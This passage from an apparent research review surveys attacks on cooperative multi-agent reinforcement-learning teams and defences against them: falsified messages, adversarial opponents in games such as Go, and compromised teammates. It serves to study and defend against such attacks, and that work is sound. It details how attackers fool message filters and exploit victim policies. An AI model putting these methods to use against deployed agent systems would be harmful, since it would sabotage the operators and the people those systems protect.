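Standen and colleagues chose a strong attacker to explore the worst case. To rank its victims, the attacker needs every agent's observations, incoming messages and neural-network parameters, and it has to finish its calculations before the messages arrive. An intruder who controls one link in a real network would know far less. Tu and colleagues' attacks were weaker when they relied on surrogate models, which suggests that such an intruder could do less damage.

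Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, needed only observations of a trained team to build an attack. Their attacker learns to imitate the agents, infers the rewards from their behaviour and then manipulates only their messages. They report that the attack reduced the reward by 201% compared with an equivalent baseline method, and they also got favourable results on real swarm robots. Nobody has yet tested whether the ranking of victims, messages and moments in *Finding the Weakest Link* would hold if the attacker used an imitation instead of the real network.

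The games are also small, with only three agents in three of the five tasks and small observations in all five. Standen and colleagues expect larger observations to weaken the attack, because a change of fixed size is then smaller in proportion. They tested only agents trained with Q-learning, two ways of communicating, and channels without delays, noise or restrictions on which agents can communicate. A network defender might receive a warning several steps late, and its own actions can take several steps to complete, so the best time for an attacker to alter a message could be long before the damage appears.

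All of these teams were also undefended. Agents trained with corrupted messages, or agents that checked incoming messages against their own observations, might be vulnerable at different moments and to different changes.

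## Experiments on defending agents that communicate

A teammate's message is most useful when it describes something the receiver can't see, but that is also when the receiver is least able to check it. Some defences compare a message with other evidence, some repair suspicious messages or give them less weight, and one trains the team to manage without any particular message. Unlike the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), the voting method with a certificate, the defences below are supported only by experiments, so the evidence for each depends on which attacks its designers tried.

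### Checking messages against overlapping views

Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, rely on the fact that agents close to each other see partly the same things. Each agent compresses its observation into a short list of numbers and sends them to its neighbours with an estimate of their precision. A Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to ordinary observations, predicts how closely two agents' numbers should match, given their relative positions. The receiver then weighs three explanations for each message:

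- Truth: the message matches the others as closely as the agents' positions imply.
- Plausible lie: the message describes a scene that could occur but has no connection with the sender's surroundings.
- Implausible lie: the message describes a scene unlike anything in normal experience.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that each sender is truthful, and the receiver multiplies that sender's message by that probability. The defender needs no examples of attacks, but it must assume a maximum number of liars.

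As a simplified example, suppose each message is a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The receiver's own observation is 1, 10% of senders lie, and all lies are plausible. The table gives the probability that a neighbour is truthful.

| Expected correlation between the two views | Neighbour sends 1 | Neighbour sends −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 86% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% |

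A contradiction almost certainly reveals a lie when the receiver's view overlaps heavily with the sender's, but the receiver learns nothing about the sender's honesty when their views have nothing in common.

In the first experiment, six agents each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide whether the photograph showed an aeroplane or a car. One agent sent false messages. This agent was faulty (it had no goal), naive (it was unaware of any filter), cautious (it kept its messages within the normal range in case there was a filter) or omniscient (it was trained against the filter). The table shows the other agents' accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

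| Defence | No attack | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | – |
| Each message judged alone | 74.5% | 72.7% | 73.3% | – | 54.0% |
| Gaussian-process filter | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

The omniscient attacker that beat the simpler filter counts as cautious against the Gaussian-process filter. Comparing messages with one another therefore raised accuracy against this attacker from 54.0% to 73.5%.

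The Gaussian-process filter rarely detected the omniscient attacker it faced, and removed only 15% of the extra error that this attacker's messages caused. It helped mainly by forcing the attacker to send milder false messages. Mitchell and colleagues argue that every filter that leaves honest messages alone has this limit, because a capable attacker can always make its messages resemble honest ones. They suggest judging a filter by the damage from the strongest attack that gets past it.

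Underestimating the number of liars reduced accuracy much more than overestimating it. With three cautious liars among eight agents, accuracy was 70.7% when the filter allowed for three but 53.6% when it allowed for two. Allowing for three when there was only one reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The second experiment used the exploration task from Blumenkamp and Prorok's study of selfish newcomers. After 58 steps, a fully cooperative team had covered 71.9% of the free cells without the filter and 70.4% with it. A naive newcomer cut coverage to 44.5%, about the same as moving at random, and the filter raised it to 64.9%. Against a newcomer trained with the filter in place, coverage was 56.5%. A simpler defence, taking the median of the incoming messages, reduced coverage to 50.9% even when nobody attacked. Each agent could see a 16 × 16 window of a 24 × 24 grid, so the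 agents' views overlapped far more than those of defenders of separate network zones would.

### Detecting altered messages and rebuilding them

Xue and colleagues paired their learned message attack with a learned filter. A detector network estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a reconstructor network rewrites the flagged messages before they reach the receivers. Training both networks requires knowing which messages the attacker altered and what they originally contained, information that only a simulator can supply. They also trained the reconstructor to leave genuine messages unchanged, because the detector sometimes flags them by mistake.

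The filter raised TarMAC's success rate under attack from 87.2% to 96.4% at a small road junction, compared with 99.9% without an attack. In the larger traffic task, it raised the rate from 88.8% to 93.2%, compared with 94.9% without an attack, but the uncertainty there was about eight percentage points either way. CommNet's return recovered to nearly its normal level. When Xue and colleagues replaced either the detector or the reconstructor with random choices, the teams did poorly.

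The reconstructor can recover a message from its altered version because this attacker adds its changes to a genuine message and is penalised for large ones, so much of the original survives. If an attacker replaced the whole message, none of the original would be left to work from. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* similarly objects that a receiver can't restore a lost message, because a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know.

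The filter was also vulnerable to an attacker that adapted. When Xue and colleagues froze it and retrained the attacker, CommNet's return fell by about 30% in one version of the predator-prey task and 20% in the other. They responded with R-MACRL, which treats attack and defence as a game between two growing collections of policies:

1. Play every attacker against every filter and record the team's return.
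2. Find the equilibrium, a random mixture of attackers and a random mixture of filters such that neither side can gain by changing its mixture.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the collections and repeat until the new policies bring no improvement.

Mixing filters can guarantee a higher average score than using either one alone. In an invented game, filter 1 earns the team 40 points against attacker A and 28 against attacker B, while filter 2 earns 32 and 38. Filter 2 is the better single choice because it guarantees at least 32 points. Using filter 1 a third of the time and filter 2 otherwise earns an average of 34.7 points against either attacker.

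The gains were also modest, with R-MACRL raising the team's average return by between 2% and 11% over a single filter in the CommNet and NDQ tasks. Xue and colleagues don't report testing the finished mixture against a new attacker trained against it.

The filter still restored coordination when two of four agents sent malicious messages, though it took longer to train. A majority vote isn't guaranteed to work with that many attackers. However, the two attackers didn't coordinate their attacks, and the filter had trained on those attacks.

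### Giving doubtful messages less weight

In most communicating agents, a neural network mixes all incoming messages together, which makes it hard to isolate the influence of any one of them. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* introduces ADMAC, which keeps their effects separate. The agent first computes a base preference b(a) for each action a from its own observation and memory. For each message j it computes another set of preferences uⱼ(a), and a reliability estimator assigns the message a weight wⱼ between 0 and 1. The agent then adds everything up and converts the totals into probabilities:

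v(a) = b(a) + Σⱼ wⱼ uⱼ(a), and p(a) = e^v(a) / Σ_c e^v(c).

Take the server's defender from the small office network, and suppose it can only wait or restore. An intruder has taken a workstation and is moving towards the server. One teammate reports this truthfully, and an attacker sends a false all-clear. The invented preferences are:

| Source | Wait | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Own observation | 0.5 | 0 |
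| Honest report | −1 | 1 |
| False all-clear | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The next table shows how the weights change the decision.

| Weight of honest report | Weight of false all-clear | Total for waiting | Total for restoring | Probability of restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No false message | −0.5 | 1.0 | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 27% |
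| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.75 | −1.25 | 5% |

Good weights remove nearly all of the attack's effect. If the estimator can't distinguish the messages and gives both a weight of 0.5, the agent still usually makes the wrong choice. If the estimator gives the wrong message the higher weight, the agent does worse than with no weighting.

To train the estimator, the designers mixed genuine messages with random and deliberately misleading ones. They labelled a message reliable if it gave an above-average preference to the action the agent would most likely have chosen without tampering. In the example, that action is restoring, so the honest report is reliable and the all-clear isn't. Under this definition, a tampered message can also count as reliable if it favours restoring.

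The experiments tested teams of five agents on three tasks: collecting food, finding prey and hunting treasure. In the treasure task, each agent knows where its own treasure is but depends on others to collect it. The attacker altered each message with a fixed probability, using random noise, the most harmful of ten random messages, or one of two gradient methods. ADMAC finished the tasks fastest overall, ahead of AME, undefended TarMAC and a team trained on attacked messages. In the prey task, it was faster than TarMAC even without an attack. A version with a perfect estimator did better, so some of the remaining damage came from misjudged messages.

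The test attacks differed from those used in training. In the main experiments, the calculated attacks aimed to make the best action less likely. In additional experiments, they aimed to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, and ADMAC also performed well against these. The paper doesn't specify whether the gradient attacks took the reliability weights into account. An attacker that did so could search for harmful messages that were likely to receive a high weight.

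### Training a team not to rely on a few channels

Ma and colleagues had found that a minority of T2MAC's channels carried most of its communication. Their defence, DMAC, works without inspecting messages. It trains an adversary that decides at every step whether to block the channel between each pair of agents (36 pairs for nine agents). The adversary's reward rises when the team does badly and falls with every channel it blocks, so it learns to pick the channels that matter most. The team then retrains while the adversary blocks those channels, which pushes the team to use others.

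The table shows T2MAC's win rates without an attack and, after the slash, under a learned message attack.

| Defence | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% / 27.8% | 87.4% / 30.1% | 91.7% / 45.8% | 88.6% / 37.9% |
| AME | 82.2% / 37.6% | 88.3% / 42.4% | 91.9% / 50.8% | 89.2% / 40.5% |
| R-MACRL | 80.9% / 33.2% | 84.9% / 39.8% | 90.8% / 47.4% | 88.0% / 38.2% |
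| DMAC | 83.7% / 60.4% | 89.5% / 62.7% | 93.8% / 70.4% | 90.7% / 66.3% |

DMAC also improved performance when nobody attacked, perhaps because retraining led the team to use helpful channels it had neglected. In StarCraft, the standard deviation of channel use fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while the average hardly changed.

Training with missing messages helps surprisingly well against false ones. A team that can work without any single message probably gives each one less influence, so a false message has less effect. Ma and colleagues don't test this explanation separately.

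The poor results for AME and R-MACRL are harder to interpret. AME's guarantee holds only if the attacker controls a minority of messages, and the main text doesn't state how many senders were corrupted. R-MACRL did much better in its own paper, where its filter had trained on the attack it faced. It is also unclear whether the attacker learned a new attack against each defended team or reused one learned against the original team.

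### Two defences from late 2026

*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Herald, a module that compares each message with what the sender could be expected to send. Herald attaches to a trained team without changing the agents' policies. It was designed mainly to fill in lost messages, but it also includes a verifier for hostile ones. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) also addresses lost messages.

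The verifier predicts a probability for each possible content of the next message, based on the receiver's own information and the messages it has already accepted. It then measures how surprising the actual message is (the negative logarithm of its predicted probability) and how uncertain the prediction was (the average surprise expected). Suppose a teammate has four possible actions and the prediction gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each. A message reporting one of the unlikely actions has a surprise of 4.6, compared with an expected 0.17. If all four actions were equally likely, any report would have the expected surprise of 1.39 and would not be suspicious. The verifier also checks the message against those from other teammates, giving more weight to the ones it trusts. Herald discards messages that score below a threshold and uses its own prediction instead.

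Hu and colleagues tested the verifier in a StarCraft battle with six agents and 90% of genuine messages lost. When messages were not attacked, Herald won 52.5% of battles. The attacks changed some of the 33 fields in a message, replayed old messages or used gradients to choose harmful values. With one to six agents hijacked, the verifier restored much of the lost performance. About one message in ten was still genuine during these attacks, so the receivers always had some honest information.

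The experiments used a separately trained verifier for each type of attack, so the defender has to know which type to expect. The paper describes no attack designed to get past the verifier. When the attacker changed only ten fields, the agents sometimes did better with the verifier switched off, because it discarded whole messages that were mostly true.

In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) change the message format instead. Their system, Herm, gives every object, attribute and value its own random vector, typically with up to 256 numbers, and combines these vectors into a message by fixed algebraic rules. Random vectors of that length are nearly perpendicular, so moderate noise seldom makes one look like another. The receiver can reverse the rules to read out what the message describes.

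Herm's protection varied widely between tasks. Under the strongest one-step gradient attack, its success rate fell from 100% to 92.7% and 90.2% in two versions of Hallway, a task in which agents must reach a goal at the same time. In two StarCraft battles, it fell from 67.2% to 18.6% and from 79.0% to 25.1%. Herm also addresses only distorted messages, so a compromised teammate could use the same rules to encode a false report that others would decode without error.

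### How the defences compare

| Defence | What the defender must know about the attack | Corrupted senders tested | Change when nobody attacks | Test against an attacker that knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process filter | Maximum number of liars | 1 of 6; up to 3 of 8 | +1.2 points (images); −1.5 (coverage) | Yes; 63.5% accuracy, against 76.2% unattacked |
| R-MACRL | Labelled examples of attacks | 1 agent; 2 in some tests | −2.5 to +1.0 points in tests by Ma and colleagues | Yes; the single filter lost 20–30%, the mixture gained 2–11% on it |
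| ADMAC | Examples of random and gradient attacks | Any message, with a fixed probability | No loss reported; faster in one task | Not clear |
| DMAC | Nothing about false messages | Not stated | +2.1 to +5.7 points | Learned attack; retraining not clear |
| Herald | Type of attack | 1 to 6 of 6 | Not reported with the verifier on | No |

The percentages come from different games, teams and attackers, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The last column matters most for security, and only the first two rows have a clear result there. In both, an attacker that trained against the defence regained a good part of the attack's effect. The other three defences had weaker tests, which can't rule out the same result.

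A team could also combine DMAC with the Gaussian-process filter or Herald, because DMAC changes how the team communicates while the other two inspect incoming messages. Nobody has reported testing such a combination against an adaptive attacker.

### A lie or an unseen truth

A receiver can check a message only if it has other evidence about the same fact, and the defences use different kinds of evidence. The Gaussian-process filter relies on neighbouring views sharing a scene. ADMAC uses the receiver's memory, so an agent that has already searched a location can dismiss a report that the target is there. Herald uses regular patterns in a teammate's behaviour over time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but did not test, checking whether a sender acts as if it believed its own message.

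None of these defences helps much when only one agent sees a sudden event. An honest report of the event contradicts expectations just as a lie would, and no other agent's observations can confirm it. The ADMAC paper acknowledges that its defence is weaker when messages are likely to carry unique information.

This may also explain why studies disagree about how much AME reduces performance. It caused no loss in the tests by Ma and colleagues, but it slowed teams in all three of ADMAC's tasks. When Song and colleagues added it to another communication method in Hallway, the team succeeded only 5.3% and 3.6% of the time without any attack, which they attribute to every message being essential in that task. They plot the results for the same method without AME only as a curve, so the exact loss is unknown.

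Network defence is probably more like Hallway than the image task. In CAGE 4, two defenders might both notice a suspicious connection between their zones, but only the defender in a zone can see an intrusion that stays inside it. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) train defenders in the CybORG simulator to develop their own messages, but the papers on the defences above don't test those defences on teams of this kind.

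Reducing the weight of an unconfirmed warning may not stop false warnings from causing needless restores. In the small office network, the server's defender puts the probability of an intruder at 47% after one alarm and restores the server if that probability exceeds 55%. A genuine warning from its teammate raises the probability before any alarm from 10% to 40%, and a false one should leave it at 10%. On these numbers, after one alarm, the defender should restore the server if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that the warning is genuine. An attacker could therefore trigger a needless restore with a warning that the defender considers very likely false.

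## Experiments with hostile opponents and compromised teammates

Checking messages and sensor readings does not stop an attacker who tampers with neither. An opponent can lead a trained agent into mistakes through ordinary moves, and a compromised teammate can make its team lose by choosing bad actions. Researchers have tested both kinds of attack mainly in games. A few of the experiments below also alter observations, either to take control of one team member or to find out how little an attacker needs to know.

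### Opponents trained against one victim

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers for two-player games between simulated robots, such as a penalty shootout and a wrestling match in a round arena. The victims had learned by self-play, practising against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Each attacker trained against a single victim whose policy stayed fixed. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that such attackers have won after less than 3% as many training steps as self-play took.

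A skilled human could easily beat these victims, so in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. Their attacker could submit any board position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but had no access to the parameters. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead.

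When the researchers blocked such passes, a second attacker learned to lead KataGo into leaving a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. It won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting specific flaws rather than by playing Go well. Human experts have since used the ring attack to beat several superhuman programs.

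Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the original attacker then never won. After further training, which took 8% as much computing as the defence, it won 92% of games with a slight variant.
- Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender produced a program that beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker won 81% of games against it, with less than 5% of the defender's training compute.
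- A program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, also lost to ring attacks.

The second defence gave partial protection, because attacks became less reliable when the program searched further ahead. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at the deepest search setting. To a human player, the variants of the ring attack look much alike and are equally easy to stop. The programs apparently learned to recognise particular versions without learning the general idea behind them.

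Liu and colleagues similarly warn that retraining a victim against one strong attacker can leave it weaker against others. They propose training attacker and victim at different speeds, so that the victim improves against the worst available attack instead of the latest one. They prove that this method converges to the most robust policy, and it produced victims that were harder to exploit in simulated wrestling and a simplified form of poker.

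They also consider an attacker who controls the hostile agent only part of the time. At each step the agent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's expected return changes by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker needs a good deal of control to do serious damage holds for short tasks, but at γ = 0.99 their bound is about as loose as the one for false observations. It allows a total loss once the attacker controls one step in 200. Partial control also makes the attack harder to notice. In the wrestling game, their attackers with partial control won as often as unrestricted ones while behaving much more like normal opponents.

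*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write and revise the attacker's reward. The attacker also gets extra training on moments when a single bad action would harm the victim most. It had higher success rates than earlier methods, but it can see everything the victim observes.

### SUB-PLAY: attacking with a restricted view

Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker can treat a fixed victim as part of its environment. They designed SUB-PLAY for attackers that can't see everything and tested it in two games. In Predator-prey, two or three predators chase one to four faster prey around obstacles. The attacker controls the prey, and the predators are the victims. World Communication adds food, a forest that hides agents inside it, and a lead predator that sees everyone and can direct the others.

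The attacker's view is restricted in one of three ways:

- Uncertainty: each predator drops out of view with a fixed probability, as it might with a noisy or blocked sensor.
- Distance: the prey see only predators within a certain range.
- Region: the prey can't see predators inside the forest.

"Partially observed" in the paper's title describes only the attacker's view. In the formal model, every victim sees the full state.

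A single attacking policy has to cope with observations that change abruptly as predators appear and disappear. SUB-PLAY gives each situation its own policy:

1. If there are N victims, the attacker defines N + 1 subgames, one for each number of victims it might see, from none to all. Each prey has a separate policy and a separate store of experience for every subgame.
2. The attacker estimates how often each subgame occurs. Under uncertainty, if each predator is visible with probability μ, the share of steps with k visible predators is (N choose k) μᵏ(1 − μ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. For the other two limits, it keeps a running average, since the shares can change as the prey learn. In one test with a distance limit, the share of steps with no predator in sight rose from 3% to 14%.
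3. The attacker stores each step under its own subgame and sometimes copies it to others, so that policies for rare subgames also get enough practice.
4. It trains all the policies and keeps the best version of each.
5. During the attack, each prey counts the predators it can see and switches to the matching policy.

The probability of copying a step from subgame j to subgame k depends on how rare k is and how similar the two subgames are. If k accounts for a share pₖ of steps, and that share is at most λ, the probability is

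(λ − pₖ + σ) to the power |j − k| / √(N + 1),

limited to the range 0 to 1. Here σ is the standard deviation of the shares, and Ma and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

Suppose there are three predators, each visible 75% of the time. All three are out of sight on only 1.6% of steps, so a policy for that case would have little data if it learned only from those steps. Under the formula, a step with one visible predator has an 81% chance of being copied into that policy's store, and a step with three visible predators has a 54% chance. The store for three visible predators already receives 42% of all steps, and a step with no visible predators has only a 13% chance of being copied into it.

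### What SUB-PLAY achieved

Ma and colleagues compared SUB-PLAY with Victim-play, an earlier method that trains one policy against a fixed victim, and with prey that move at a constant speed and turn only after collisions. The table gives the results for two prey and three predators that learned with MADDPG, an algorithm with a central critic. Each cell shows the share of episodes with a catch, then the average number of collisions between predators and prey.

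| What limits the attacker's view | Simple prey | Victim-play | SUB-PLAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each predator out of view 25% of the time | 90.0% / 12.6 | 78.2% / 7.8 | 57.9% / 3.1 |
| Each predator out of view 50% of the time | 91.8% / 13.3 | 72.7% / 7.2 | 58.3% / 3.2 |
| Short range (0.5) | 94.2% / 13.5 | 72.8% / 6.2 | 56.3% / 3.1 |
| Long range (2.0) | 92.0% / 13.2 | 67.0% / 4.9 | 58.9% / 3.3 |
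| Forest (World Communication) | 83.7% / 10.0 | 71.8% / 3.8 | 48.9% / 1.4 |

Across all team sizes and two learning algorithms, SUB-PLAY cut the victims' combined performance on the two measures to 52% of normal under uncertainty, 56% under distance limits and 59% under region limits. These reductions were 32%, 27% and 50% larger than with Victim-play. Dividing the game into subgames did not help by itself. Without sharing experience or selecting the best policies, the attack did worse than Victim-play in all five rows of the table.

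The attack was also cheap. Against MADDPG victims, training took an average of 46 minutes, compared with 32 hours for the victims themselves.

In Predator-prey, practice against the particular victim mattered a great deal. The victims caught prey that had learned by self-play, against predators of their own, about as often as they caught simple prey, in 92% of episodes when each predator was out of view 25% of the time. In World Communication, self-play did help. The victims caught those prey in 70% of episodes, about as often as they caught Victim-play's prey but far more often than SUB-PLAY's. SUB-PLAY's prey were also specialised, and simple rule-based predators caught them slightly more often than they caught simple prey (31% against 26%).

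Even under attack, the trained predators made a catch in more than half of the Predator-prey episodes, about twice as often as the simple predators.

The attack still worked when the prey could not see the predators at all. Predators caught blind prey in 63.8% of episodes and prey with a full view in 62.6%, though blind prey had more collisions (4.5 against 3.3). Prey that failed to see each predator 25% of the time did best, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the simpler input.

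The prey's tactics may explain why sight made so little difference. They fled to the edge of the map at top speed from different directions, and in World Communication they ignored both the food and the cover of the forest. Fast prey can do this without knowing exactly where their pursuers are. Both test games reward running away, so the result may not apply to attacks that require reacting to what the victim does.

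### Three defences against SUB-PLAY

Ma and colleagues tested three defences. One was adversarial retraining, in which the victims train against the attacker and the attacker then adapts. It did not stop the attack in any of five rounds. Another, fine-tuning the victims during deployment, had only a limited effect, probably because their policies changed too little.

The third defence was a policy ensemble, a pool of policies from which the victims choose. It changed the attack's effect by less than 0.3% when the attacker could practise against every policy in the pool. The theory would predict this, because a fixed pool with a fixed selection rule is still a fixed victim.

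When the attacker could practise against only a third of the policies, its effect fell by an average of 13% across 30 settings. The reduction reached 43% in one setting, but in four others the attack became slightly stronger. Ma and colleagues recommend replacing the policies in the pool regularly and making them more diverse, but they didn't test how much either change would help.

### Taking over one team member

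A compromised teammate has an advantage over an outside opponent because the team depends on its contribution. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in a StarCraft battle with five units on each side. The attacker targeted one predetermined unit in a team trained with QMIX.

Their attack has two steps. First, the attacker uses reinforcement learning to find the actions by that unit that would most reduce the team's reward. It then alters the unit's observations so that the unit chooses those actions itself. To measure the first step separately, Lin and colleagues also controlled the unit directly:

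| How the attacker chose the unit's actions | Team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.0 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.1 | 3.4% |
| Lowest Q-value for the unit | 10.5 | 1.0% |
| Lowest estimated Q-value for the team | 10.6 | 1.4% |
| Learned policy | 9.4 | 0% |

The random choices account for most of the damage. In an evenly matched battle, a team of five almost always loses if one member stops being useful, even if that member acts without a plan. The result is strong evidence that the team had no spare capacity, but weaker evidence that a clever attacker is much more dangerous than a broken unit.

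Under the simpler rules, the unit walked out of the enemy's sight and survived the battle. The learned policy instead hid the unit until its teammates were nearly defeated, then moved it towards the enemy to die as well. Occasionally the unit drew teammates away with it.

Altering the unit's observations lowered the team's reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as the 10.65 points from direct control, and the team lost every battle. The average change was about as large as moving four of the unit's 96 input values from one end of their range to the other. Lin and colleagues used the unit's internal parameters to calculate these changes, so the second step was a white-box attack.

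Later studies found similar weaknesses. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Guo, Chen and colleagues lowered the win rates of QMIX and MAPPO teams from 100% to below 15%. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same battle as Lin and colleagues and also altered what one unit sees. Its attack reduced the team's reward and win rate more than several earlier methods did.

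### Leading teammates astray

A compromised agent could do more harm by drawing its teammates into mistakes. Li, Guo and colleagues trained an attacker to do this in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023). The attacker controls one team member and uses only ordinary actions. During training it has access to the full state and its own reward, but not the victims' parameters. During the attack it acts only on its own observations.

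When an attacker is rewarded for influencing a victim, influence is commonly measured by mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the victim's next action minus the uncertainty that remains once the attacker's action is known. The attacker can increase mutual information by making the victim less predictable, or by matching its own actions to what the victim was going to do anyway, which does no harm. Li and colleagues found that rewarding mutual information often made attacks weaker than using no influence reward.

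They kept only the part that reflects changes in the victims' behaviour, and gave it a direction. A second learning agent picks a target action for each victim, looking for combinations that hurt the team most in the long run. In games with a fixed list of actions, the attacker then receives

r = r_attack − λ Σᵢ Σₐ |pᵢ(a) − tᵢ(a)|.

Here r_attack is the attacker's reward from the game, λ sets the weight of influence, and pᵢ(a) is the predicted probability that victim i will take action a next. The target tᵢ(a) is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for all others.

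Suppose a victim has an 80% probability of shooting at enemy A and a 20% probability of shooting at enemy B, and the attacker wants it to shoot at B. The inner sum is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If the attacker's move makes the two choices equally likely, the sum falls to 1.0. With λ = 0.1, that drop gains the attacker 0.06 points.

The attack beat other methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, half of them StarCraft battles and half robot-control problems. One comparison method trained the same compromised agent without the influence reward, so the loss of a team member doesn't fully explain the difference. In a battle of 10 units against 11, the attacker drew some teammates onto a slower route. The team reached the enemy in two groups, and its members spread their fire over several targets instead of destroying one at a time.

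Li and colleagues also tested their attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the other attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the rest gathered as usual. Under theirs, the hostile robot led one other robot to join it instead of the main group. The effect was statistically significant over ten trials per method, but most of the team still completed the task.

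The Bayesian-game defence described earlier was designed for compromised teammates like this one. Li and colleagues found that the teams it outperformed also made the mistake of dividing their fire between enemies.

### Attacking the agents that come to help

Most attacks on teams target one agent at a time, which gives its teammates a chance to compensate. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that also disrupts the teammates that respond. The attacker first forces a harmful action on one randomly chosen agent. In the main tests, it then does the same to a group of responding teammates for the next three steps.

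To predict who will help, the attacker calculates how the team's training method would adjust each agent's Q-values after the first attack. It converts the old and new Q-values into action probabilities p and q, and measures the difference as

Σₐ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a)).

If one teammate's probabilities for two actions would shift from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, its score is 0.23. A teammate whose probabilities would shift only to 85% and 15% scores 0.01, so the attacker targets the first one.

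The attacker also chooses when to start an attack. A neural network predicts the next states of the battle, and the attacker estimates how much a full attack would lower the team's Q-value at each possible starting point. It is more likely to start when the estimated drop is large.

Lee and colleagues' defence, WALL, trains a team while Wolfpack attacks it. The table shows average win rates over six StarCraft battles. The single-agent attacks in the third column come from a varied collection of learned attackers. ROMANCE is an earlier defence that trains against these attackers.

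| How the team trained | No attack | Random attacks | Single-agent attacks | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Against random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Wolfpack's effect varied widely between battles. It cut the win rate of ordinary QMIX to about 10% in a battle with a mixed army and 11% in one with eight identical units, but only to 84% in a three-against-three battle, where the single-agent attacks did more damage.

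The comparison also favours Wolfpack because the attack limit counts the steps attacked, not the agents. Wolfpack can disrupt three helpers in one step and use no more of the limit than another attack that disrupts one agent. Part of its advantage may therefore come from attacking more agents. But the choice of which helpers to attack and when also matters. Lee and colleagues tested a version that made both choices at random, and it did less damage in the two battles they examined.

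WALL's results are encouraging because it did better against random and single-agent attacks than teams trained specifically against those attacks. In one replayed battle, the agents still free to act moved back to protect those under attack, and the team won. The test attackers were new, but they used the same method as the ones in training. Lee and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker designed to get around WALL. That test would be the most informative, because defended Go programs beat known attacks but lost to new ones.

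Wolfpack is also more a stress test than a realistic intrusion, because its attacker has access to the full state and the team's value estimates and can override any agent.

### Attackers that know almost nothing

At the opposite extreme, Andam and colleagues asked how much harm attackers can do without access to the training environment or knowledge of the agents' actions, rewards or policies. Their attackers know only the number of agents and the size and range of each agent's observations, and they can add small changes to those observations.

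The study, first posted in August 2025, considers two such attackers. One can read observations before altering them and uses Misalign, the attack described earlier, which makes the agents' observations harder to predict from one another. Misalign normally learned from 5,000 steps of observations, and larger samples didn't consistently help.

The other attacker can alter observations but not read them. It uses the Hadamard attack, which needs no samples and pushes each agent's observation in a direction perpendicular to the others. For example, if two agents each see the coordinates of a target, the attacker could add (ε, ε) to one observation and (ε, −ε) to the other. Both agents then head for the wrong place, and they disagree about where the target is.

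In food-gathering tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat an attack based on imitating the victims in 6 of 10 cases. Hadamard did consistently more damage than random noise in food gathering and in a simulated warehouse, but was hardly better than noise in three of six StarCraft battles. Misalign came close to a white-box attack in two of the six battles.

Misalign stayed effective when it altered the observations of only half the agents. Its targets were the agents whose observations were easiest to predict, on the assumption that the rest of the team relied on the same information. Using this rule to pick targets for Hadamard increased the loss of reward by 6 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the type of game.

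The attacks often delayed the teams without stopping them completely. The table shows how much longer the food-gathering agents took under Misalign at the largest permitted change.

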